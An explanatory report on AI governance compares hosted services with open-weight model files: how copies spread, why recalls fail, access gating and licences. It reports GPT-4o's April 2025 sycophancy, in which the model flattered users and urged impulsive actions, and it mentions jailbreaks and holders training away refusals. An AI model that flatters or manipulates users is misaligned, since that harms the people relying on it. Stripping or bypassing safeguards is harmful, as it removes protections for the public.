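# Model weights and hosted services in AI governance: what changes when anyone can hold a copy

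## What a weight file is and what a hosted service adds

Model weights are the numbers an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. They determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer that trains a model can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access over a network, as Anthropic does with Claude. Users of such a hosted service see the outputs but never hold the weights. A developer can also publish the weights, as Meta has done with Llama and the Chinese company Moonshot AI has done with Kimi. Anyone can then download the weight file and run the model on their own machine. A model released this way is called open-weight.

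Many controls on AI depend on a company that runs the model for its users and can block requests, keep records, correct faults or withdraw the product. When someone runs a copy on their own computer, no company is in that position. People disagree about whether the law should treat the two cases differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes opposing ideas. One is to impose special requirements on some open-weight models, such as more rigorous testing before release. Another is to exempt them from requirements that apply to other models, such as reporting to regulators.

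### What it takes to run the file

During training, software repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the weights, which are numbers, to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which studied open weights in 2024, describes weights as values the model has learned to achieve an objective its developers specified.

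To use the numbers, a holder, meaning anyone with a copy on storage they control, also needs the model's design, which fixes how the numbers combine, a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model works on, software to carry out the arithmetic, and a computer with enough memory. For a published model, most of this is free. Hugging Face is a platform from which people download weights. Moonshot AI's page there for its flagship model, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, includes working instructions a few lines long. One set loads the model with a free library called Transformers. Another uses two commands to install and start a program called vLLM. The holder's machine then accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, the interface through which other programs reach a hosted service.

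Hardware is the expensive part of running a model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between releasing a model and making it usable. It estimates that the chips for running Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, cost $200,000 or more. A small model derived from DeepSeek's R1 runs on a personal computer.

A holder can change the model as well as run it. Fine-tuning is further training that alters a finished model's behaviour, for example to improve its command of a language that the original data covered poorly. It takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch, as NTIA points out. A holder can also change the model without new data by storing the weights at lower precision (quantization), removing some of them (pruning) or merging several models into one. Each of these changes produces a derivative, a new file made from the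 old one.

### How large the file is

The size of a weight file follows from a simple product:

file size in bytes ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model's parameters are roughly the same thing as its weights. The developer chooses how precisely to store each one, using two bytes for 16-bit precision, one byte for 8-bit, or half a byte for 4-bit. A model with 20 billion parameters takes up about 10 GB at 4-bit precision, and one with a trillion parameters takes up about 1 TB at 8-bit.

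Actual files run a little larger because developers rarely compress every part equally. The smaller of the two open-weight models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 20.9 billion parameters. OpenAI stored about 19.1 billion of them at 4.25 bits each, which makes 10.2 GB. If the remaining 1.8 billion take two bytes each, they add 3.6 GB. The total, 13.8 GB, agrees with the 12.8 GiB that OpenAI lists (a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB). Models of this size can run on ordinary computers. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) reports experiments on a MacBook Pro with a repackaged 12.1 GB version of the same model and a 7.0 GB version of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google.

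The formula also holds for very large models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured its download folder at 958.52 GB. Willison (2026) gives 595 GB for the later Kimi K2.5, or a little under five bits for each of its trillion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, stored in the same 4-bit format that OpenAI used, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The formula gives about 1.5 TB, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports a download of 1.56 TB. Only 104 billion of those parameters are used to produce any one piece of text, but the holder has to store them all.

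A consumer drive can hold any of these files, though drives have become much more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *State of play* (2026) found a 2 TB solid-state drive on sale for $399, up from about $150 a year before, and Gear Live's *A 2TB SSD Now Costs $400* (2026) puts a 4 TB hard drive at around $240. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, by Bengio and colleagues' estimate, but a student could afford to store a copy of one.

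### What the operator puts around the file

An operator that serves the same weights over a network surrounds them with other software. The service links each request to an account and checks it against that customer's limits. A filter, often a separate, smaller model, screens the request before the main model processes it. Another filter screens the answer, and the service logs the exchange. The operator can also swap in a corrected model overnight or stop serving the model. Operators differ in how much of this they build.

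| Layer | In a hosted service | On a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | The operator knows which customer sent a request and can ban that customer | Anyone with the file can run it |
| Rate limits | The operator caps how much each customer can use | Only the holder's hardware sets a limit |
| Request and response filters | The operator screens what goes in and what comes out | None, unless the holder installs them |
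| Logs | The operator can review past use | Any records stay with the holder |
| Updates | One replacement reaches every user | The holder keeps the old version for as long as they like |
| Off switch | The operator can withdraw the model | The developer has none |
| Trained-in refusals | Part of the weights | Travel with the file, but a holder can train them away |

Refusals appear in the last row because they are the only safeguard in the table that is built into the weights, through training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the same distinction. Monitoring, filters and user bans require control over access, so nobody can apply them universally once the weights are public. Refusal training remains, but AISI considers it "often easily reversible"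 for someone who has the weights. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card", on the grounds that other people would build the systems around these models and make their own decisions about safety. OpenAI adds that businesses that want the protections of its own service will in some cases have to rebuild them.

Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can add the controls of a hosted service themselves. A hospital that runs an open-weight model can give its staff accounts, filter their requests and log every exchange. But the hospital decides whether to do this, and a holder with bad intentions can decide not to. Many holders want open weights because no outside operator is involved. NTIA mentions health care and finance, where firms may not want to send data to a developer, and AISI notes that a provider cannot change or retire a model that its users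 hold themselves. Controls that gave a developer access to private copies would take away some of these advantages.

The layers also do not prevent all misuse of a hosted service. Users find prompts that bypass the safeguards of closed models ("jailbreaks"), and Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still succeed at a high rate. But an operator that discovers a successful attack can patch the service and close the attacker's account.

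The operator need not be the developer. Willison observed that soon after Moonshot published Kimi K3, seven companies were serving it through a marketplace called OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Firms that run models on their own computers for customers are called inference hosts, and each decides which of the layers in the table to provide. If Moonshot withdrew K3 from its own service, the other hosts could keep serving it. A model can therefore be both open-weight and hosted.

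### From fully closed to fully open

Bengio and colleagues set out a range of access levels, with an example for most of them. Google's Flamingo is the most closed, since outsiders cannot use it at all. Midjourney v7, an image generator, is available only through its maker's own application. Anthropic's Claude 4 is also available through an API, so other companies can build products on it. OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune GPT-5 through its API. Customers can change the model's behaviour this way, but both the original and the fine-tuned weights stay on OpenAI's machines. People often call all of these models closed.

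Anyone can download the weights of Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, unlike those of models whose developers keep the weights private. BLOOM, a model from the BigScience research project, also comes with its training data and code, under a licence that restricts certain uses. Developers of the most open models release everything without restrictions.

Developers also use intermediate options between these steps. NTIA describes two: giving weights to vetted researchers while withholding them from the public, and staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually so that problems can surface before the next step. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own applications and API, then within weeks put the weights on Hugging Face in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). For a regulator, the step from API to download matters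 most because it is the first one a developer cannot reverse.

People often use "open source" and "open-weight" interchangeably, but "open source" is narrower. Open-source software usually comes with a permissive licence, and an open-source model should also come with the materials behind it, including training code and data. Experts disagree about which components an open-source model must include. Bengio and colleagues explain that Llama fails on both counts because Meta attaches restrictive conditions and leaves out the training code. The licence for Kimi K3, a newer model, requires any company that serves models as a business to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before commercial use, once the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Willison gives Moonshot credit for calling the model "open weight" and never "open source". Such terms can matter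 a great deal to a large inference host with lawyers and assets, but they have much less effect on a private holder, because the file works the same whether or not the holder follows the licence.

### Four ways a copy reaches a private drive

Publication is the most visible route, and most of the policy debate concerns it. The developer decides to release the weights, and it is publicly known that the developer made that decision.

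Copies can also get out against the developer's wishes, through a leak that starts with someone who has legitimate access or through theft by someone who doesn't. NTIA cites press coverage of a Meta language model that leaked online in March 2023. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. They think a stolen closed model could be worse than a published one, because it may be more capable and lack the precautions that a developer takes before a planned release.

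A third route is delivery inside a product. A company that wants its software to work offline can install the model on the customer's phone or laptop, and a 7 GB file is small enough for that. The customer then has the weights on their own device, perhaps without knowing it. Solaiman and colleagues remark that powerful on-device models are hard to monitor, for the same reason that any local copy is.

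The last route is sharing between holders. A hosting platform can delete its copy, but people who already have the file can still pass it on. Developers sometimes use this route for the release itself. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders supply pieces of the file to one another, so no single party controls distribution.

These routes can deliver identical files, but depending on the route, a regulator may have to pursue a publisher with a known address, an unidentified thief, a manufacturer, or a stranger who passed on a link.

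### Where a rule could attach

Lawmakers who want to govern a model have to choose whether their rule applies to the file, the service, the model's abilities, or the person who controls the file.

A rule about weight files applies even to a copy on an unplugged drive, but it has to define which files count, which is difficult. The gpt-oss-20b that OpenAI published and the 12.1 GB repackaging are the same model for most purposes, but their contents differ. A rule that identified files by their exact contents would miss the repackaging and every fine-tuned derivative.

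Rules about services have clearer targets. Moonshot and the inference hosts that offer Kimi K3 have customers, records and something to lose, and they can operate every layer in the table above. A person who runs K3 only for their own use provides no service, so such a rule doesn't apply to them.

Lawmakers could instead base rules on what a model can do, and treat a dangerous ability the same wherever the weights are held. This approach would also cover distillation, which copies a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its outputs. But someone has to measure the abilities, and fine-tuning can change them afterwards. NTIA argues for judging open weights by their marginal risk, the risk they add to what closed models and other technologies already pose, so that the law does not treat them more harshly than alternatives with a similar balance of risk and benefit.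 The agency adds that the existence of one unsafe system does not make it wise to distribute another.

A rule that applies to whoever controls the weights would cover a developer that never publishes anything, a thief and a hobbyist, since all of them hold weights. Enforcing it depends on finding the holder, which is easy for a company with a data centre and hard for someone with a $400 drive. Lawmakers can also combine these approaches, for instance by choosing which models a law covers based on their abilities and placing the duties on whoever offers those models to the public.

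## How copies spread and why a release cannot be undone

When a developer publishes a weight file, other people copy it, and the developer sees only some of the copies. Some downloaders convert the file to smaller formats and upload the results under their own names. Others share it directly with one another or keep it on a drive at home. A developer who regrets the release can delete the original upload, but this does not remove the other copies.

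### From one upload to many files

Copies of Microsoft's Mage-Flow, a family of image-generation models, remained available after the official repository disappeared from Hugging Face. Microsoft had posted the models there on 22 July 2026. Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow* page offers versions repackaged for a program called ComfyUI, including one at 8-bit precision. M-vdBerg's *Mage-Flow* page offers a mirror, which is a copy at a new address, made from official files the user downloaded around 30 July, while Microsoft's repository was still up. M-vdBerg repeats Microsoft's restriction to research use and adds that re-hosting involves no safety review.

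Many people now download models from groups that repackage them. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 and found that three groups that mainly convert other developers' models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. People who use these copies may never visit the original developer's page, so deleting that page would not affect them directly.

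Fine-tuning adds further generations. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, of which thirteen were quantized versions and five were fine-tuned. The other 128 descended from two of the fine-tuned versions. Most people who made these derivatives therefore built on a file that IBM did not upload, sometimes under licence terms that had changed along the way.

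Files can also spread without a platform. Mistral AI released its first model, Mistral 7B, in 2023 by posting a magnet link on Twitter, according to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*. A magnet link is a short string that identifies a file by its contents instead of its location, and a BitTorrent program uses it to find people who have the file. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises such links for a large catalogue of open models and promises that nobody can take them down. There is no central server to shut down, but the promise goes too far, because a link works only while somebody with the file stays online to share it.

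Finally, copies end up in private storage. A copy on an unplugged drive generates no traffic and appears in no catalogue, and its owner can upload it again years later.

### How often people repackage a model

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026) measured the repackaging of open-weight models that users had modified to remove their safety training. The researchers searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything that 15 prolific producers had published. This gave them 17,727 candidate repositories, the pages that hold a model's files. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the candidates into original modified models, compressed copies, merges, datasets and irrelevant results. The sample, from January 2024 to early March 2026, contained 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies per original.

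A few producers raise this average. Other users made roughly 1,800 compressed copies of the 192 originals from one producer, huihui-ai, or more than nine per original. The remaining originals average just under two. No human checked GPT-5's sorting, and the figures count repositories, not distinct sets of weights. They also exclude other hosting platforms, private repositories and direct sharing, so they are a poor guide to the total number of copies. People may also repackage models modified for this purpose more or less often than ordinary ones.

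10a Labs concludes that removing one original repository removes "one node in a mirrored distribution graph rather than the model itself". This is true of any model that somebody has already repackaged. But an average of 2.4 could include many originals that nobody copied, and deleting one of those could remove the only public version.

Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, so the copying also depends on fewer people than one would expect from the totals. One of those accounts, Triangle104, later disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 repackaged models. 10a Labs says copies of these models survive elsewhere, but it collected its data before the account disappeared and so cannot show how many of them did.

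### What download counts miss

Nobody knows how many people hold a popular model. Download counts on Hugging Face don't measure this, because they count requests for a model's files, including requests from automated software (Lambert and Brand, 2026, *The ATOM Report*). The roughly 1,500 leading open language models that Lambert and Brand track had a combined 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026.

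This figure can greatly understate or overstate how many holders a model has. A company that downloads a model once and installs it on a thousand servers adds one to the count. Cloud providers may also keep their own copy and serve customers from it. Automated tests inflate the figure by repeatedly downloading the same small models. Longpre and colleagues found that the software tests for vLLM, a program for running models, kept downloading a small, outdated Meta model. To reduce such distortions, they counted at most one download per user per day and, for many of their results, ignored models more than a year old.

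Even an accurate download count would record only how often files left the platform. It would miss copies that people later passed on and still include copies they had deleted. Small models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, receive about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 TB, so they are probably stored on far fewer private drives than the model's fame suggests.

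### The odds that every copy disappears

A simple model shows why full recall is so hard. Suppose *n* people hold a copy, the developer asks them all to delete it, and each complies with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then:

chance that no copy survives = pⁿ

expected number of surviving copies = n × (1 − p)

If 1,000 holders are each 99% likely to comply with a recall, the chance that no copy survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. A 99% compliance rate would be excellent for almost any product recall, but about ten copies would likely remain.

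When *p* is close to 1, the probability of full recall is approximately e raised to the power of minus the expected number of surviving copies. Full recall is therefore likely only when that expected number is well below one.

| Holders | Chance that each one deletes | Expected surviving copies | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
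| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The first row describes something like a release to a few vetted testers, whom the developer could contact individually. After a public release, the developer doesn't know *n* and can't contact most of the holders.

The model's weakest assumption is that holders act independently. Copies often disappear together, as Triangle104's did. Suppose the 1,000 copies sit in ten accounts of 100 each, and each account has a 99% chance of disappearing with all its copies. The expected number of surviving copies is still ten, but the chance that none survive rises from 0.004% to 90%. Deletion works best where many copies depend on one decision. A hosted service is the extreme case, because one company controls every copy even if the model runs on thousands of machines.

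Other departures from the model make recall harder. Holders differ in how willing they are to delete their copies. If 999 of them would certainly comply and one never would, average compliance is 99.9%, but the chance of full recall is zero instead of the 37% in the table. The number of holders can also grow, since anyone who keeps a copy can make more, and news of a withdrawal can prompt people to save a file they would otherwise have ignored.

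The model also assumes that every surviving copy is equally accessible. In practice, one copy on a popular platform is enough for everyone who wants the file, even if strangers can't reach ten others on forgotten drives. Withdrawing a release can therefore make an AI model much harder to find, even when copies remain.

### Withdrawals in practice

OpenAI has released models both as hosted services and as downloadable weights, so the two can be compared directly. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished installing the update on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing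 instructions that accompany every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback could not undo earlier conversations, but it reached every ChatGPT user without any of them having to do anything.

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b a few months later. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare the two releases. They report that gpt-oss-120b was downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month and point out that OpenAI could not have reversed this release. OpenAI could have deleted its own page to stop new downloads there, but it could not replace or switch off the copies that people already had.

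On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, the first of its Llama language models, only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the whole package, as *Runaway LLaMA* recounts. When VICE asked about the leak for *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny it and defended its practice of sharing models with researchers.

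Meta then sent takedown requests. In one that March, Meta (2023) asked the code-sharing site GitHub to act against a repository called llama-dl, which it accused of hosting the model or helping people download it. Meta alleged that all or most of the copies other users had made of the repository also infringed its rights, so GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories. This was a large correlated deletion, which the independent model leaves out, but it had no effect on the torrent. In a letter to Meta that June, released by Senator Blumenthal's office (2023), senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley described the model as available to anyone in the world "without monitoring or oversight" and asked what Meta had done to track where it had gone.

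The letter also mentions Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA. They took it down shortly after release because it gave false and troubling answers, but LLaMA itself continued to circulate.

Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2 in April 2024, but still too late. Its researchers published the language model and then admitted that they had "accidentally missed" a required safety test. According to a report excerpted on Slashdot, company policy required approval from an internal Deployment Safety Board before publication. The researchers deleted the model within hours, but 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, an inference host, had already made it available to its customers. Although these holders were few, each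 had chosen to republish the file, so *p* was close to zero for them.

In 2025, Google removed Gemma, its family of open-weight models, from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her. Google said that people who were not developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, a use it had never intended, according to Android Authority. Developers kept their access through the API, and *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint* notes that the weights remained available for download.

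In a follow-up letter, published by her office in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Senator Marsha Blackburn correctly objected that removing Gemma from AI Studio did nothing to stop the hundreds of applications developers had already built with the same weights. She also demanded that Google shut its models down until it could control them, but Google could do that only for the models it runs itself. Even if it had closed the Gemma API and deleted the official downloads, those applications could have kept running. She also wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma. If that figure comes from a download counter, it measures requests for files, and the number of people could be far smaller.

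The withdrawal may well have achieved Google's aim. Casual visitors who wanted a quick answer from Gemma lost the easiest way to get one, and few of them would install a model at home instead. Meta and Microsoft, however, needed to reach everyone who had the file, and they could not do that.

### What removal still achieves

Most people take the easiest route to a model. Bengio and colleagues describe removal from hosting platforms as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although motivated ones can still find stored or re-hosted copies. Casper and colleagues likewise accept that ending a service can make a model much less accessible, even though existing copies keep working. 10a Labs offers some support for this view, finding that application developers rarely use a modified model until someone has compressed it and listed it in a convenient catalogue. Removing the convenient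 versions could therefore reduce use even while other copies remain.

Since three accounts made half of the compressed copies in its sample, 10a Labs expects platforms to affect availability more by acting against a few large repackagers than by acting against the many people who make originals. Removing one model has less effect when its equivalents remain. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July the platform had hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safeguards removed, and many were still there in November. A would-be attacker who lost access to the first model could pick another in minutes.

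Old copies also become outdated. Longpre and colleagues observe that better or more efficient versions of a model usually appear well within a year. Lambert and Brand report that Meta's models supplied 37.4% of the text that leading open models produced through the OpenRouter marketplace in January 2025, and none a year later. These figures cover only the ten most used open models each month, so "none" means that Meta's models had dropped out of the top ten. Longpre and colleagues also warn that OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all users.

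People can keep using a model long after it falls out of fashion. In Lambert and Brand's data, total downloads of Llama models rose from about 324 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026, though automated software probably accounts for some of the increase. Around a tenth of new derivatives were still built on Llama. An old model also keeps its abilities. If it could help someone write convincing fraud emails in 2024, it can still do so, even if nobody would now choose it for serious programming. Ageing therefore reduces a released model's marginal risk mainly because newer models can do the same things, which is little reassurance if the newer models are freely available too.

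### Fixes that holders must choose

Most faults in a model do not require a full recall, and a developer that finds a security hole or dangerous behavior would usually rather correct it. A host can install the correction for every user at once. OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's system prompt, for example, took effect before the company began the rollback. Bengio and colleagues note that the developer of an open-weight model can publish an update but cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it.

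A conscientious holder first has to hear about the fault, which is difficult if they got the model from a repackager or a friend. They then have to download the corrected version, which takes under 20 minutes for gpt-oss-20b on a connection of 100 megabits per second, but about 35 hours for Kimi K3. Holders who have fine-tuned the old version must repeat that work on the new one and test the result. The developer can sometimes reduce the effort by issuing the correction as a small add-on file, but the holder still has to install it.

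Businesses that build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, as Bengio and colleagues point out. If IBM corrected a fault in Granite 3.1, the models derived from it would not be corrected automatically. The makers of the first generation of derivatives would have to rebuild their versions, then the makers of the second, and so on through all five generations. If one of them had lost interest, everyone further down the chain would have to keep the fault or find another model to build on.

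A malicious holder has no reason to switch to an update that strengthens the model's refusals, because the old version is more useful to them and will keep working. Publishing the fix can also draw attention to the weakness in copies that lack it.

People who use an open-weight model through an inference host are as easy to reach as users of a closed model, provided that the host acts.

Holders can also benefit from being able to refuse an update. OpenAI's tests and trials with a small group of users missed the fault in GPT-4o, and the update that introduced it reached every ChatGPT user in about a day. A clinic running its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept the version it had already tested until others had tried the new one.

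## Restricting access and monitoring use

A clinic that runs its own copy of a model can decline an update and use the model without any outside company knowing. Users of a hosted service can do neither. The operator decides who may use the model, can usually see what they ask it, and can shut them out if they break its rules.

### One model with two sets of rules

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that want to use Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply through a verification programme. A law that classified models only by their weights would treat the two as one model, although Anthropic offers them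 to different users on different terms.

In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, Van de Meer (2026), who writes a German blog about IT security, describes running into similar safeguards on another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5. While he was programming that September, a classifier, a filter that sorts requests by subject, labelled his session "cyber". The service cut off the answer and switched him to Opus 4.8, an older, weaker model. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user didn't type can also cause a switch. Van de Meer applied for verification that day, went through an identity check and got his access back.

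Ten days later Anthropic reorganised the programme into three tiers, described in its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work and get models with fewer blocking classifiers. Every tier includes the company's most capable models, but the tiers differ in how much Anthropic lets a customer do with them. Anthropic still blocks most cybersecurity work on the models it sells to everyone, because the abilities that help a defender find and fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the arrangement as a trade in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. Anthropic can offer that trade because it keeps running the model after approving the customer.

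The filters also hinder people with harmless tasks. The previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, shared one set of weights too, but the blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to its cyber safeguards, even though the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. Paddo also reports a benefit from the safeguards. In Anthropic's own attack tests, the weaker fallback model answered every successful attack, so the attackers never got the stronger model's help.

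### Identity checks and bans

A ban has little effect if the banned user can open a new account with another email address, so operators sometimes check who their users are. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users may have to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks. They present a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for instance to review an appeal, but does not keep copies.

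Anthropic bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, and for reasons unrelated to dangerous requests, such as the user being under 18 or signing up from a country it does not serve. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that, from June 2026, a small group of users with flagged accounts could submit identification as part of an appeal instead of being suspended outright.

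These checks establish who someone is, which is weak evidence of what they intend. A verified employee can misuse a company's account, and a criminal can pay somebody else to pass the check. But if a verified customer starts to behave like an attacker, the operator can close the account, and the customer will have no copy of the model to keep using.

### A gate on a download

A developer can also screen people before letting them download weights. Applicants say who they are and what they want the model for, accept terms, and receive the file if the developer approves. Meta did this with the first LLaMA, and someone posted a copy on a public message board about a week later.

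Requiring approval to download a model's weights lets the developer choose who gets the file directly, but it doesn't stop those people from sharing it. If a developer approves 100 people and each independently has a 99% chance of keeping the file private, there is only about a 37% chance that none of them leaks it. After the first leak, people the developer would have rejected can get the model without applying. The developer can revoke the leaker's approval, but that only stops them from downloading the file from the developer again.

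It also matters little whether access restrictions keep out people who lack technical skill. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a developer's own. They point out that ordinary users do not have to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because a professional team can do it once and publish the result. However, they think the largest models mainly benefit well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. For those models, the cost of hardware keeps out some people whom an access form would not stop.

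Researchers have tried to design access restrictions that still work after users download model weights. In a split deployment, the user runs part of the model and the developer runs the rest, so the user needs the developer's server for every answer. Casper and colleagues describe two problems with this approach. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, and how its size affects the difficulty of doing so is not well understood. The two parts also have to exchange data for each piece of text they generate, which slows the model down.

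A developer could also lock a model to certified hardware, though many smaller users could not afford the specialised machines. Or it could release the weights in encrypted form and keep the only means of preparing inputs for them. Existing systems for computing on encrypted data are practical for models with tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Casper and colleagues don't count any of these arrangements as open-weight release in the usual sense, because users cannot run the full model independently, but they see the arrangements as possible intermediate steps in a staged release.

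### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Z.ai took such intermediate steps, by simpler means, with its model GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Z.ai said it would use the time to test the model and strengthen its safety controls.

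Z.ai explains on the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, that it used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and changed only the later stages of training. As it scaled up that training, the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected, and its scores on tests of exploiting flaws more than doubled.

According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and offered the model through its API. It published the full weights last, after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. Z.ai staff helped write this account, which presents the release as an example for other developers to follow.

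Until Z.ai published the weights, it had the same powers as any host and could still have decided not to release them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article on the release, calls these powers temporary guardrails. It contrasts them with the permanent approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models to exploit security flaws.

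The value of the delay depends on how people used it. Security teams with early access could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had the weights, but two weeks is a short time to repair much software. Z.ai also announced the length of the delay in advance, which suggests that it expected to release the weights regardless of what the tests found. Even so, it did more than developers of open-weight models usually report. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded models from 2025, including Z.ai's own GLM-4.5, and of six prominent image and video generators, and found no mention of staged deployment. They caution that a developer may have taken steps it did not document.

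The release of GLM-5.3 also made Anthropic's restrictions on access to Mythos less effective. A person whom Anthropic turns away, or who would rather not show a passport, can download GLM-5.3 and use it for the same kind of work. Anthropic's verification therefore protects the public mainly from whatever Mythos can do that the best downloadable model cannot. According to Axios, Chinese open-weight models were closing that gap in August. Restrictions on a hosted model may still delay attackers, but only until someone publishes the weights of a comparable model.

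### Licences in place of a gate

A developer that cannot control who holds its model can still set terms for its use. It can attach a licence, which permits use of the file on certain conditions, or a use policy, which lists forbidden purposes such as fraud or surveillance. Hosted services also have use policies, which operators enforce by closing accounts. To enforce its terms, the publisher of a weight file has to learn about a breach, identify the holder and persuade a court to act.

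The terms also have to reach the holder, and often they do not. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected licence information for 1.6 million models and 364,000 datasets on Hugging Face. They then searched GitHub for programs that used any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". They checked the code for instructions that run a model, to exclude programs that only mentioned one in a comment. This left about 136,000 repositories that used nearly 7,000 of the models. In 35.5% of the cases where an application used a model, the developer had dropped the model's restrictive clauses and published the application under permissive terms, which allow almost any use.

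The more restrictive a licence was, the less often it survived, with one exception.

| Type of licence on the model | Share of applications that kept the same type |
|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% |
| Share-alike (derivatives must carry the same terms) | 1.7% |
| AI-specific, with restrictions on use | 0.4% |

The exception is the non-commercial licence, which limits holders more than a share-alike licence does but survived somewhat more often. The bottom row matters most for safety because its licences are the ones that ban harmful uses. These licences commonly let developers put their own code under different terms if they include the original terms with it. The researchers scanned for every licence in a repository, so they should have found most copies of the original terms that developers included.

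Most of the developers who dropped licence clauses were probably careless, and few would have wanted to do anything the licence forbade. The researchers built a tool that suggests compatible licences, and it could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in applications, which suggests that most developers could have complied without much trouble. But a person who receives such an application may never learn that the model inside it came with restrictions.

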